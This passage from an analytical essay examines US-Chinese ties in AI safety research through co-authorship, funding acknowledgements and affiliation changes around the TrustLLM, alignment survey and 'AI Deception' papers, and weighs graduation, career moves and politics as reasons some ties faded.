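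This looks much more like Huang joining a Western network than a partnership across two countries. In a partnership, Huang's old teachers at Sichuan or hosts at Tsinghua might be expected to co-author later papers or send more students by an agreed route, but no such papers or students have turned up. Huang's most recent Chinese award is a student prize from Sichuan in June 2024, and nearly all the later ones come from American companies, universities or public research programmes.

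Many international partnerships arguably start this way. A student who moves abroad keeps friends at home, becomes a professor, and years later recruits from the old university or applies for a joint grant. Huang is still a doctoral student, so it is too early to rule this out. But expecting such a partnership would be a prediction about the 2030s, and the record so far contains no evidence for or against it.

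The move greatly benefited Notre Dame, which gained a doctoral student who was already a corresponding author of a widely read paper. Huang presumably benefited even more.

### Who paid

Shared funding would be good evidence of a tie between institutions, because a joint grant normally requires both sides to sign something. TrustLLM has none. The January 2024 preprint acknowledges one grant from the US National Science Foundation. In the conference version, Huang and colleagues give a fuller list:

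- a Microsoft research award to Sun and Huang
- the National Science Foundation grant and a grant from Lehigh, which supported Sun, Hanchi Sun and Yixin Liu
- a US Department of Energy contract covering Bhavya Kailkhura's work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory

All of the acknowledged funding is American, and Huang is the only visiting student listed among the people it supported. The other four may have worked unpaid, lived on money from their home universities, or had other unacknowledged support. If a Chinese university paid a student's living costs, it was funding an American project without credit.

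No shared grant has turned up for the alignment survey either. Zhonghao He's CV lists only personal grants and scholarships, none from a Chinese body. They include a 2025 safety research grant from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that also has a profile of Qiu and may have funded the two jointly. Even a joint grant to two researchers in Cambridge, Berkeley or London wouldn't link Peking University to any partner.

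### What national co-authorship figures would miss

US-Chinese cooperation on AI as a whole was large before these surveys began, but its growth was slowing. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2023 that joint US-Chinese publications had roughly quadrupled since 2010, more than for any other pair of countries, but had grown by only about 2% between 2020 and 2021. Those figures end before ChatGPT came out, so they can't show whether cooperation has grown or shrunk since. No comparable count for AI safety has turned up, so we can't tell whether these teams are typical.

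Such a count would also work badly for these cases, because national statistics usually assign a paper to countries by its authors' institutions. TrustLLM would count as US-Chinese cooperation because two of its authors are at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, but TrustGen would not. The papers by Zhonghao He and Qiu could be counted either way, depending on which of Qiu's affiliations are listed. A rise or fall in the national figures could therefore reflect students changing the affiliations they list as much as any change in who works with whom.

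### Why some ties faded

Graduation largely explains why repeat co-authorship is fairly common in these cases while ties between institutions are absent. Zhonghao He's Cambridge degree ended in July 2025, and Duan's had ended earlier. When a collaboration depends on a student, the university's part in it ends when the student graduates, but the collaboration itself can continue. Zhonghao He and Qiu, for example, wrote more together after Qiu had gone abroad than before.

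The two Western authors who dropped out altogether had both left university research, which may explain why they stopped taking part. McAleer went to OpenAI and then Anthropic, and O'Gara went to an organisation that funds research. Companies may restrict what their staff publish and with whom, and a grant-maker has little reason to publish technical papers. But working for a company doesn't always prevent collaboration, since *AI Deception* has authors from Microsoft Research, Tencent and Alibaba, as well as Qiu with the Anthropic affiliation.

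The effect of political tension between the US and China is harder to assess. Of the five, the three at British universities all published again with someone from the Peking University team, but McAleer and O'Gara, the two at American universities, did not. If two of the five had dropped out at random, there would be a one in ten chance that both were at American universities. This suggests politics may have played a part, but McAleer and O'Gara's career changes also explain the pattern.

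*AI Deception* is evidence against a strong political effect. It has four authors at American universities, compared with two in the 2023 alignment survey, so researchers in the US could evidently still put their names to a Peking University project in late 2025. But an author list doesn't show who declined an invitation because of a funder's rules or worries about a visa. Asking the researchers who wrote the 2023 survey whether they were invited to work on the 2025 one would be more informative than counting names.

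The simplest explanation is that most of these ties were never meant to last. A survey is a finite job, and by Zhonghao He's own record the work took about four months. Someone who writes a chapter on interpretability or comments on a draft has no obligation to do more, so the lack of a second paper doesn't suggest a quarrel. Most of the ties that lasted had something beyond the survey to sustain them. Zhonghao He and Qiu shared a research question, Huang and Xiangliang Zhang had a doctorate to complete, and Concordia's staff worked for an organisation whose purpose was to maintain the contacts.
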